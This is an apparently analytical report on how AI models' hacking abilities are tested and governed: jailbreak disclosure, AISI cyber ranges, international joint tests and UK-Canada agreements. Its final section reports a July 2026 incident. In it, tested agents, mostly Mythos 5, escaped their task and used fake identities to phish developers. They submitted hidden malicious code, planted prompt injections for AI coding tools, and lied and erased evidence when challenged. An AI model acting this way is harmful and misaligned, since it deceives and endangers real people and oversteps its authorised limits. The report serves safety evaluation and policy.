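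Severity is also harder to judge, because the same jailbreak might be trivial in a homework tutor and serious in an agent with access to a company's network, and the person who finds it may not know where the model is used. Kate S and Kirk left this question open. Each developer grades reports by its own rules, which are often unpublished, and has a reason to play down embarrassing reports. Anthropic has since published a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

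A single jailbreak can also work on models from several companies. Someone who finds a flaw in shared software can report it to CERT/CC, an American coordination centre that has passed such reports to all the affected makers since 1988. There is no established equivalent for jailbreaks. OpenAI and Anthropic run bounties for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but participants must sign confidentiality agreements that do not clearly allow them to warn another company. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want these agreements to expire once the flaw is fixed or after a set period, and want an independent body to receive reports. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and might benefit from such a system, but he also has first-hand experience of the current system.

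*Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 suppliers of AI products and found that 36% offered no way to report a flaw and only 18% mentioned risks specific to AI. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

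Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks is closer to what Kate S and Kirk had in mind. Anyone may submit a report without a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish at a time agreed with Anthropic. The programme does not pay for reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic opened it because of pressure from the US government, which had reportedly forced the company to suspend Claude Fable 5 over the model's hacking ability. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to CERT/CC. The tool is at an early stage, and developers can ignore the reports it delivers.

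## Simulated cyber attacks as tests of frontier models

Someone who gets past a model's safeguards gains only as much help as the model can give. AISI measures that ability separately by asking models to hack into computers it has set up for the purpose. The work began in 2023, and the institute has repeatedly needed harder tests. Its staff first questioned models in a chat window, then gave them short hacking exercises, and later commissioned simulated networks for them to attack.

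### Capture-the-flag tasks and cyber ranges

In a capture-the-flag task, a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. The flag proves that the attack worked, so nobody has to judge the quality of an answer. AISI has 96 of these tasks. They test skills such as finding flaws in software, attacking websites, breaking weak encryption, and working out what a program does without seeing its source code. AISI uses 70 of them for comparisons with older models, as described in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

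| Level | Experience a person would typically need | Tasks among the 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical background but little knowledge of security | 18 |
| Apprentice | About 1 to 3 years in cyber security | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | Over 10 years | 8 |

A real intrusion usually takes many steps across several machines, and a model that is good at each step might still fail to complete the whole attack. AISI therefore also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* introduced two ranges, The Last Ones and Cooling Tower. In both, the attacker starts with a foothold inside the network. The Last Ones imitates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates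 that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Cooling Tower is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, the kind of equipment that runs factories and power stations.

During a run, a program called a scaffold passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the results. The model then issues further commands until it succeeds or reaches a limit. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in AISI's cyber tests, the model is told whether it has completed the task but gets no hints about partial progress. Long runs produce more text than a model can read at once, so the scaffold can replace older text with the model's summary of it.

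The usual limit is a token budget, which covers everything the model reads and writes, including its private reasoning. The count rises quickly because the model rereads the record before each command. With a record of 100,000 tokens, 1,000 commands would use about 100 million tokens, AISI's limit for one run on The Last Ones.

Tests with a small token budget can understate a model's ability. On the two ranges, progress rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each tenfold increase in tokens added a similar number of steps, and the researchers saw no plateau. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security firm Irregular, likewise concludes that testers need large budgets to see what recent models can do. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models generally scored higher at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks. A small fixed budget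 can therefore hide some of the progress between model generations.

Safeguards could distort the results in a similar way. If a model refuses to attack a network, the tester doesn't learn whether it could have carried out the attack. AISI tested models on its hardest range with their cyber safeguards disabled. The results apply most directly to an attacker who has found a good jailbreak or has an equally capable model without safeguards. An ordinary user would get less help. In OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

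### Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It solved expert-level capture-the-flag tasks 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. No model could complete a task at that level before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

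It failed to finish Cooling Tower. But it got stuck among the range's ordinary office computers, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

Anthropic then gave AISI a newer version of the same model. The newer version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, the first time any model had completed the industrial range, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs.

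The rise from three successes to six looks large, but chance could easily explain it. Suppose the two versions were equally good, and that 9 of their 20 runs succeeded in total. There are 167,960 ways to choose which nine. Fisher's exact test counts the choices that would divide the successes at least as unevenly as three and six:

p = 2 × (10 + 450 + 5,400 + 25,200) ÷ 167,960 ≈ 0.37.

Two identical models would therefore show a gap this wide more than a third of the time. Even the Cooling Tower result is inconclusive. If the earlier version failed all ten attempts, identical models would show a gap that wide about 21% of the time. The newer version was probably better, but the case for that depends on other tests.

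### How fast capability is doubling

AISI also tracks progress with a "time horizon", the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. AISI timed experts on over a third of its short tasks and used estimates for the rest. It then used each model's successes and failures to calculate the task length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. This was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025.

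In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. This raised the estimated annual growth from a factor of about 2.8 to about 5.9.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then went well beyond both trends. At the faster rate, seven months of growth from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes would give 16 × 2^(7/4.7) ≈ 45 minutes. The trend itself would have been higher, because Sonnet 4.5 was somewhat behind the best models at the time. But AISI has six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and the newer version of Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit.

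The longest of those tasks would take an expert 12 hours, so AISI could no longer tell where the models' reliability would start to fall. It had few human timings for the six longest tasks and few models from which to calculate a trend. Still, leaving out any one model changed the 4.7-month doubling time only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Results from METR, a non-profit that measures time horizons on software engineering, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months. AISI said Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 might be an isolated jump, and did not claim that they had started a faster trend.

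AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens per task for these estimates, partly because the best models would otherwise succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon. Newer models tend to gain more from extra tokens, so the limit probably holds them back more than it does older ones. If so, real growth has been faster than the published figure.

### Epoch AI on whether Mythos was overhyped

Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview dangerous enough to start Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to the model and up to $100 million in credits to find and fix flaws in their software. Sceptics thought the company was exaggerating the danger. They pointed out that GPT-5.5 did about as well on many tests and had launched without causing a disaster. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed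 the public evidence.

Epoch AI distinguished finding a flaw in software from writing an exploit, the code that uses the flaw to break in. It combined about fifteen sets of tests, most of them of exploit writing, into a single index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

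According to the review, the disagreement arose partly because some comparisons with GPT-5.5 used the earlier version of Mythos Preview, which was close to it, while Project Glasswing's participants had the stronger version. AISI's first result of 3 in 10 therefore came from a weaker model than the one companies were already using.

Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview had improved much at finding flaws. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing had also sharply increased spending on the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, heavily checked software for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Its main advantage may be that it can write an exploit to check whether a suspected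 flaw is real, which saves human reviewers time.

AISI's assessment was compatible with this. It described Mythos Preview as a step up from earlier models and said the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody had access to them, but that it could not say the same of well-defended systems. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Epoch AI's index includes AISI's results, and the ranges were among the tests that raised Mythos Preview's score most. The index also drew on exploit-writing tests from other groups, which showed a similar jump.

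AISI's tests cannot settle how well models find flaws, because the people who built The Last Ones planted its weaknesses for a model to find. Finding them demonstrates less ability than discovering an unknown flaw in software that specialists have examined for years.

### The gap to open-weight models

AISI's estimate that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months combines results from short tasks and cyber ranges. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On the range The Last Ones, it got only as far as Opus 4.5 from the previous November. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks, a gap of five months, but fell below Sonnet 4.5 on the range.

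The wider gap on the range may mean that open models are worse at sustaining a long attack. AISI treats this gap as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks, and because it cannot tell from a stalled run whether the model lacked a hacking skill or lost track of its plan. The estimate might slightly understate what open models can do, since AISI made no special effort to get their best performance.

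A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could pay for about 70 runs with DeepSeek's model, which would help most with attacks where one success in many attempts is enough. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI got round the refusals by asking again.

AISI made these measurements before any open model had matched the spring's jump in closed models, and it warned that they did not predict whether one would. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), an analysis of export controls on AI, suggests that one soon did. It describes a joint British and American test in July on a 32-step network and concludes that unaided attacks on weakly defended company networks are no longer limited to a few closed models.

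### Zero Energy

By the summer, The Last Ones had also become too easy for the best closed models. The Decoder, reporting on AISI's July results, wrote that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly completed it. AISI had said in April that ranges without defences would soon fail to distinguish between the strongest models, and it spent five months designing, building and securing a harder range.

The result, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike the earlier ranges, it has no planted route for an attacker. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes it most fully. The company's corporate, management and research systems each have their own forest, a self-contained set of Windows accounts and permissions. Administrators use a dedicated workstation for their most sensitive work, the network signs or encrypts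 its internal traffic, and security software runs on the machines.

Each model started on a computer with standard hacking tools but no account on the company's network. AISI told it to recover the password hash of the main administrator of the research systems, but gave no advice on how to do so. A hash is a scrambled form of a password, and on Windows an attacker can sometimes log in with it directly.

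| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

AISI announced the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. De Zoete, who leads AISI, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". At the median price, a dozen runs would cost about $2,000, which must be a small fraction of the cost of building the range.

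The models' methods may matter more than their speed. The models designed experiments to test their hypotheses about how the defended services worked, and built or repaired their own tools. Some of this work involved cryptography and the inner workings of operating systems. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges, where a model could succeed by recognising known weaknesses and exploiting them in the right order.

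AISI said the results supported OpenAI's judgement that both Astra models meet its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. Under OpenAI's definition, a model meets the threshold if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical real-world systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. Zero Energy is a single simulated network, so it is much better evidence of the second ability than of the first.

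Irregular reached a more cautious conclusion about one of the same models. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model could consistently find and exploit serious vulnerabilities in a range of targets, but that the abilities Irregular observed did not extend to successful attacks on "fully hardened" ones. The two findings can both be correct, because the evaluators used different targets and "hardened" has no fixed meaning. Whether they conflict depends largely on how well protected Zero Energy was.

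### What the NCSC and SpecterOps added

AISI built harder ranges after April and consulted the NCSC on them, and NCSC staff helped review Zero Energy's security architecture. This shows the NCSC contributing to a frontier model test more clearly than anything in the documents from AISI's founding or renaming. The NCSC also issued a public warning to organisations on the day AISI published the results.

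The review probably made the range more realistic. NCSC staff see which defences fail in real organisations, so they could tell AISI if the imaginary company lacked a control that a careful firm would have, or had one set up unrealistically. The review also makes AISI's description of the network as well defended more credible, and the comparison with The Last Ones depends on that description.

The NCSC's influence is harder to judge. AISI announced its plan for hardened ranges in April, when it was still testing models on undefended ones, so the basic idea may not have come from the NCSC. The security company SpecterOps had a larger part in the building. It had already designed and built ranges for AISI, which thanks the company for them in a testimonial on SpecterOps' sales page, *Cyber Ranges for AI*. SpecterOps also sells software that maps the routes an attacker could take through a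 company's network, and closing those routes requires similar knowledge. Nothing in the known design of Zero Energy appears to require secret intelligence.

A list of the changes AISI made after the NCSC's comments would help to settle the question. Testing the same models on the network as it was before the review would help more. If the models needed three hours on the unreviewed version and 15 on the final one, for example, AISI would know roughly how much difference the advice had made.

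The NCSC's review of the range's design was also useful because the NCSC had no commercial tie to OpenAI of the kind SpecterOps has. On 5 November, five days before AISI began testing GPT-6.2 Astra, SpecterOps (2026) announced that it had joined OpenAI's partner network and would use OpenAI's cyber models in its work for customers. There is no sign that the partnership affected the range, and most of the design work must have come earlier.

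### Twelve successes on one network

Twelve successes in twelve runs do not mean that GPT-6.2 Astra would always succeed. If its true success rate were *p*, the chance of twelve successes in a row would be *p*¹². Setting this equal to 5% gives the lowest rate that is reasonably compatible with the result:

*p* = 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.78.

The model could therefore fail about one run in five and still have a modest chance of a perfect score. For GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes, the lower bound on the success rate is about 76%. An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped its twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Counting that run as a failure lowers the bound to about 66%.

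The difference from GPT-5.6 Sol is much more certain than the one between the two versions of Mythos Preview. Even if Sol had made only three attempts and failed them all, the chance of such a clean split between two equally good models would be 1 in 455.

These calculations apply only to Zero Energy as AISI ran it. More runs would narrow the estimate for this network but would add almost no information about others. Zero Energy was small, had no real users and kept everything on its own premises, which is unusual today. It also had no internet connection, a sensible precaution after OpenAI agents escaped a test in July. A hospital with old equipment, thousands of users and cloud accounts is a very different target. Real networks may be easier to attack because they are untidier, or harder because they have defences that Zero Energy lacked.

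A misconfigured router made the test easier than AISI intended. The models could disguise their connections as coming from inside the network and so reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. The error gave them no login credentials, and they still had to defeat the internal defences. Their success is therefore good evidence of what they can do after an initial break-in, but weaker evidence that they could have broken in from outside. The error is only weak evidence of a failing by the NCSC, because reviewing a network's architecture will not necessarily reveal a faulty setting on one device.

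AISI also turned off a group of Windows protections that did not work well on simulated machines. One of them, Credential Guard, protects some password hashes from intruders, and the models' goal was to obtain the administrator's password hash. Turning it off may have opened easier routes to that hash, though Credential Guard would not have blocked every route. The machines also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

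Other features of the test may have made the models look weaker than they are. AISI thought a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the results. Real attackers can also build on one another's work. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a model that saved time and money by using another model's earlier progress against the same target. A criminal who bought access to a network that someone else had broken into would have a similar advantage.

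The test's most serious gap is that nobody defended the network. Zero Energy had automated security software, but no person or AI system investigated alerts or shut the intruder out. AISI had said in April that it wanted ranges with real-time incident response, and RAND also recommends tests with active defenders. Other evidence suggests that defenders would make a difference. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which introduced an open set of ranges in June, found that models left warning signs when defences were present. Irregular tested evasion separately and found that GPT-6 Astra did little better than GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeding 52% of the time compared with 51%, although Astra was better at attacking networks and exploiting flaws.

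Even GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run lasted more than five hours, which would give an alert security team time to act. But many organisations have nobody on duty at night, and an attack of median length that started at six in the evening would finish at about 9.25 the next morning.

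## Joint tests and information sharing between countries

The Zero Energy results come from a single institute. When several governments' institutes run the same test, they can check whether a result depends on one team's choices and share work that none could do alone. They also find out where they disagree about terms, such as whether a model's refusal of a harmless request counts as safe behaviour or as a failure.

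AI institutes from ten jurisdictions, including Britain and Canada, launched an international network in November 2024. The network's third and largest joint exercise tested AI agents. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, list the participants as Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. The United States belongs to the network but is not listed, although for one set of tasks the testers used the version from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

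The participants cared more about method than about scores. Two earlier exercises had shown that small changes in method could greatly alter the results, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*. The report labels the six main models only as A to F. These models are old by now, since the network published its first results in July 2025, when CAISI hosted the network's members in Vancouver, and the full report in January 2026.

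### Hacking tasks under different settings

AISI led the cyber security strand. Together with the European Commission's AI Office and Australia, it tested two open models, E and F, on 40 professional-level capture-the-flag tasks from Cybench and 79 easier ones from Intercode, both public collections. The three teams began with a common set-up, which allowed ten attempts at each task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and then each changed different settings. Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped to analyse the results.

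| Setting | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature (randomness of the output) | Values from 0.55 to 1.15 | Model E did worse at high values; Model F changed little |
| Token limit | Doubled to 5 million | Almost no extra successes |
| Tools | Python or command-line tool removed | Slightly lower scores; agents found ways round the loss but used far more tokens |
| Instructions | Added requests to reason step by step | No significant effect |
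| Number of attempts | Up to ten | Uncertainty fell over the first five, then levelled off |

The simplest case of a test's set-up altering its result was a wrong file name. In Intercode's Task 79, the agent has to break a form of encryption. The instructions referred to "encrypt.txt", but the file on the test machine was "encrypt.py". Seah and colleagues found that this mistake directly caused four of ten attempts to fail, so the agent could score at most 60%, however good it was at breaking codes.

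One such slip hardly affects a total based on 790 attempts. However, a keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment, such as missing files or failed connections, in 13% of Model E's failures and 40% of Model F's. These signs do not prove that the faults caused the failures, and the testers thought a more capable model could have worked around them. The faults might still account for part of Model E's lead over Model F.

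A model chooses each token from a list of candidates, and a higher temperature makes it choose unlikely ones more often. Between the lowest and highest temperatures, Model E more than doubled the variety of its actions on Intercode, but its score fell by about 39%. Model F's results changed much less, probably because it could choose only among the 64 most likely tokens. Model E had no such limit, so the same temperature affected the two models differently. A tester who compared them at one high temperature could have mistaken a difference in settings for a difference in hacking skill.

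The testers recommend short trial runs to find good settings for each model, and a token limit set above the point where extra tokens stop helping. In this exercise that point came before 1 million tokens. The recommendation still applies, but the figure is out of date because newer models tested by AISI kept making progress on its cyber ranges with budgets of up to 100 million tokens.

The choice of tasks affected the results more than any setting did. Model E solved about two-thirds of its attempts on Intercode and about a tenth of those on Cybench. A minister therefore learns very little from a claim that a model "solves most hacking tasks" unless the claim names the test.

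### Fraud and leaks in nine languages

Singapore led the other strand, which tested two models as agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Model A was a large closed model, and Model B was a smaller open one. The agents worked with simulated tools, so they could not send real emails or move real money.

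Some tasks were openly harmful requests, such as finding a fake passport. In others, the request was harmless but led the agent to a prompt injection with instructions to send private data or money to a stranger. The rest were harmless requests that an agent could easily handle badly, for example by posting a list of messages without noticing that one contained a password.

Model A passed about 46% of the tasks on average and Model B about 23%. These figures mix safety with competence. An agent passed a malicious task only by refusing it outright, but it failed a harmless task if it either refused or broke down technically. France concluded that testers should report results for malicious and harmless tasks separately. This seems right, because a single pass rate does not show whether an agent's failures come from unsafe behaviour or from incompetence.

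The institutes also used two further models to judge the agents' behaviour. Their verdicts differed from those of human reviewers in about 23% and 28% of cases, and were usually more lenient. In one task, an agent had to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and the judges classified the request as harmless. Automated judges make it practical to review thousands of runs, but on this evidence people still need to check their verdicts.

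Canada translated the tasks into Farsi and Telugu and reviewed the results. In one task, a user asked the agent to pose as a phone company's representative and send a customer a fake link for resetting a mobile-money PIN. Both agents refused in English and complied in Telugu, a difference that testing only in English would have missed.

The Farsi results were harder to interpret. Model B's pass rate on the sensitive information tests was 8 percentage points higher in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team suspected that this was because the model was worse at following instructions in Farsi, including an attacker's. If so, the model could become less safe in Farsi as it gets better at the language.

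The team also tried a small separate model that screens requests before they reach an agent. In Telugu, it flagged as harmful 99% of the fraud requests and 96.5% of the requests in the sensitive information set. The team saw this as a promising extra defence, but about 50 of the 79 sensitive information requests came from users who meant no harm, so the filter seems to have flagged nearly all the legitimate requests too.

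Each agent attempted each task only once in each language, so small differences between languages could be due to chance. In the cyber strand, the same model both succeeded and failed on about half of the Intercode tasks across repeated attempts. The larger lesson, that testers need native speakers and clear rules for doubtful cases, doesn't depend on the exact scores.

### The UK–Canada agreements of 2024 and 2025

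Britain and Canada announced their first agreement on AI safety in May 2024, six months before CAISI's launch. The UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership* (2024) lists staff secondments, access to British computing, and joint research on "systemic AI safety", or protecting the parts of society that adopt AI. The most concrete offer was computing. AISI would share its priority access to Britain's public AI computing resource for joint projects, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK*.

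The second agreement brought AI closer to intelligence work. On 15 June 2025, prime ministers Keir Starmer and Mark Carney promised to collaborate on frontier AI "to support our national security" and to strengthen the existing ties between AISI and CAISI. The UK government's *Joint statement between the Prime Minister of the United Kingdom* (2025) also covers separate British and Canadian memoranda with Cohere. The Canadian memorandum called for Cohere to collaborate with CAISI, so safety research was part of the plan from the start, even if ISED later emphasised public services. The leaders said the memoranda reflected existing work on AI tools for security and intelligence. In a separate passage, they promised more exchanges of intelligence officers.

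Six weeks later, the Government of Canada (2025) announced that CAISI would contribute C$1 million, through CIFAR, to the Alignment Project, a grant programme on misaligned AI that AISI runs with other funders. The contribution was worth about £550,000 at the announcement's exchange rate. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the programme had attracted £27 million. Canada's contribution was 2% of that total, while OpenAI gave £5.6 million.

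The Canadian money supports researchers in Canada. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes four projects that each receive C$165,000 for a year, with a possible second year. The first year costs C$660,000, so the original C$1 million would cover a second year for only two of them. The researchers also get computing time and expert support, which may help a small team more than the grant does.

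One of the four, led by Bei Jiang at the University of Alberta, addresses a problem that also affects joint tests. If a model passes 1,000 independent safety tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be about 0.3% (1 − 0.05^(1/1000)). At a million uses a day, that would mean about 3,000 failures a day. Jiang plans to use statistical methods for rare events to estimate such risks without waiting for failures to occur.

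### The partnership of 13 October 2026

The British and Canadian governments renewed their partnership while Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, was visiting London. The Cabinet Office statement has three parts and includes no budget or deadlines.

- **Standards.** The governments will work on interoperable standards for AI security, and choose subjects for common international ones. Compatible standards could spare a company from proving the same thing twice, once in each country.
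- **Information.** They will share more about security problems, using "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". They will also compare ways to make their own societies and economies more resilient.
- **Technical work.** They will hold regular exchanges on frontier models' capabilities, emerging risks and test methods. They are "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

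The regular exchanges are the firmest technical commitment. For example, if AISI finds that a new model can complete a harder cyber range, CAISI should learn both the result and how AISI tested the model. The wording on staff secondments is weaker than in 2024, when ministers promised measures to facilitate them. More than two years later, the governments were still exploring the idea, which suggests that any secondments so far have been limited.

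In a coordinated evaluation, AISI and CAISI could run the same test to check each other's results, or divide the work as the network did, with Canada covering languages that AISI's staff do not speak. Dividing the work would suit CAISI better for now, because it has no large testing team.

Britain and Canada have similar agreements with Australia. The UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*, from May 2026, covers capabilities, test methods and research findings. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources has announced exchanges of methods and evaluations with Canada.

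### Joint guidance since 2023

The cyber agencies were cooperating on AI before either institute had tested much. In 2023 the NCSC, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (Cyber Centre), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and 20 partner organisations issued guidelines for developers. The Cyber Centre's *Guidelines for secure AI system development* summarises their four stages: design, development, deployment, and operation. In April 2024 the Five Eyes agencies added advice for organisations that run AI systems built by others, according to CISA's *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024).

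Later documents have added to this advice without replacing it. Guidance on protecting AI data followed in May 2025, although the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) lists the NCSC, but not the Cyber Centre, as an author. The most relevant addition is the agencies' 2026 guidance on AI agents, which still lists the 2023 and 2024 documents as further reading.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) also warns testers that small changes in wording can affect an evaluation, and that agents may behave differently when tested. It asks researchers to build more realistic tests and share their findings. The agencies and the AI institutes have thus reached similar conclusions about testing methods.

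### Reports through Five Eyes channels

The October statement does not define "sensitive reporting" or specify which channels are appropriate. GCHQ and CSE already exchange secret intelligence through the Five Eyes, so the most likely meaning is that they will share some findings about AI the same way, over protected networks and between people with security clearances.

Suppose AISI found in a test that a model could exploit an unknown flaw in hospital software. Publishing the details would help attackers. The NCSC could instead warn the Cyber Centre immediately through a secure channel, and both could help hospitals protect themselves while the vendor prepared a fix. CSE might reply that a hostile group was already interested in the software, something it could not say in public. The agencies could also use the channel to share a working jailbreak or a developer's confidential information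 about an unreleased model.

Such reports would be particularly useful to Canada when it lacks access to a model. In June 2026, the Cyber Centre gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos model. The US government then forced Anthropic to suspend it, according to BetaKit's *Five Eyes alliance warns of potential AI-powered cyber threat “crises”*. Canadian officials could learn from a British report what such a model can do, but they could not use the report to test their own networks. Intelligence partners also normally need the originating country's permission to pass a report on. If a finding relied on American information, Britain might not be free to share it with CAISI's academics.

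Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. In the joint exercise, the detailed results show that Model E's performance fell at high temperatures, but the summary of findings attributes the fall to Model F, and AISI's web page repeats the error. Anyone can find the error by reading the full report. If only officials with clearances had received it, far fewer people could have noticed, and a government might have chosen the wrong settings for its next test.

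Outsiders would also be unable to tell whether AISI had found nothing alarming in a model or had secretly sent its worst findings to allies. Open publication has limits too. The joint report does not name the models it tested, so a hospital or bank cannot tell whether it uses one of the two that complied with the fraud request in Telugu.

Much of this loss is avoidable. The joint exercise relied mainly on public tasks, and its lessons about settings, translation and faulty files would help an attacker very little. Britain and Canada could publish their test methods and overall scores without releasing working exploits or intelligence about attackers, and say each year how many reports they had withheld. The October statement contains no such commitment.

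## Incidents in which tested AI agents acted against real targets

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AI agents instructed to attack a simulated network also targeted real people and organisations on the internet. AISI had run seven models a total of 122 times to compare a new cyber range with an older one, and was not looking for this behaviour. It published the result a week after discovering it.

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions (actions outside their assigned task) in 10 of those runs. Nine of the 10 were runs of Mythos 5, as its developer, Anthropic, acknowledged in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

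| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions | Actions per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 | 0.06 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

AISI traced most of the 19 actions to one agent's sustained effort, so counting actions is a poor way to measure these incidents. For example, an agent that creates a fake account, posts from it and then edits the post has taken three actions as part of one plan.

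Agents in separate runs also found one another through GitHub, a website where programmers share and review code. One posted public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents used the accounts and instructions it had left behind. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* adds that an agent wrote rules for the others to avoid using up a shared request limit.

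The comparison between models depends on whether the runs were independent. If they had been, two models equally likely to go wrong would show a gap as wide as nine in 43 against one in 35 only about 2% of the time, by Fisher's exact test. But if four of the nine Mythos 5 runs went wrong only because of what an earlier agent had done, there would be five separate cases against one, and the figure would rise to about 22%.

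### The attack on an open-source project

The most serious actions formed a supply-chain attack, in which the attacker corrupts software that other people will install. Anyone can propose a change to an open-source project, and a volunteer maintainer usually decides whether to accept it. Mythos 5 researched one project's maintainers and submitted a change containing hidden malicious code. It then endorsed the change from several fake accounts and emailed the developers under invented names. It also planted prompt injections for any AI coding tools that might read them.

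A student spotted the malicious code and later told Reuters, in an interview carried by Carrier Management (2026), that the agent had seemed human "because it was clearly lying to me". After the code was challenged publicly, the agent rewrote its history to remove the evidence, claimed that the malicious code was an accident, and arranged further endorsements timed to look independent. The maintainer refused the change. AISI found no resulting harm, but admitted that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and more because people were alert than because of any technical barrier.

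Agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into real computers during other tests disclosed that summer. AISI considered its own case different because the agent's main method was to deceive people.

### Why the agents left their task

Internet access made the incident possible, since without it an agent could have planned the same deception but could not have contacted anyone. AISI allowed access so that agents could download tools, as a human attacker would. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models, and concedes that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

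AISI had also arranged for the developers' cyber classifiers, which filter out dangerous requests, to be turned off. The classifiers might have interrupted the attack, though a filter designed to catch a malicious user may not catch an agent that misbehaves on its own.

Faulty instructions probably contributed to this behaviour. In a number of runs, AISI had misconfigured the task in a way that led the agent to believe, wrongly, that the task could not be solved within the rules. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive methods. But some agents behaved the same way when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended, so the error can explain only part of the behaviour.

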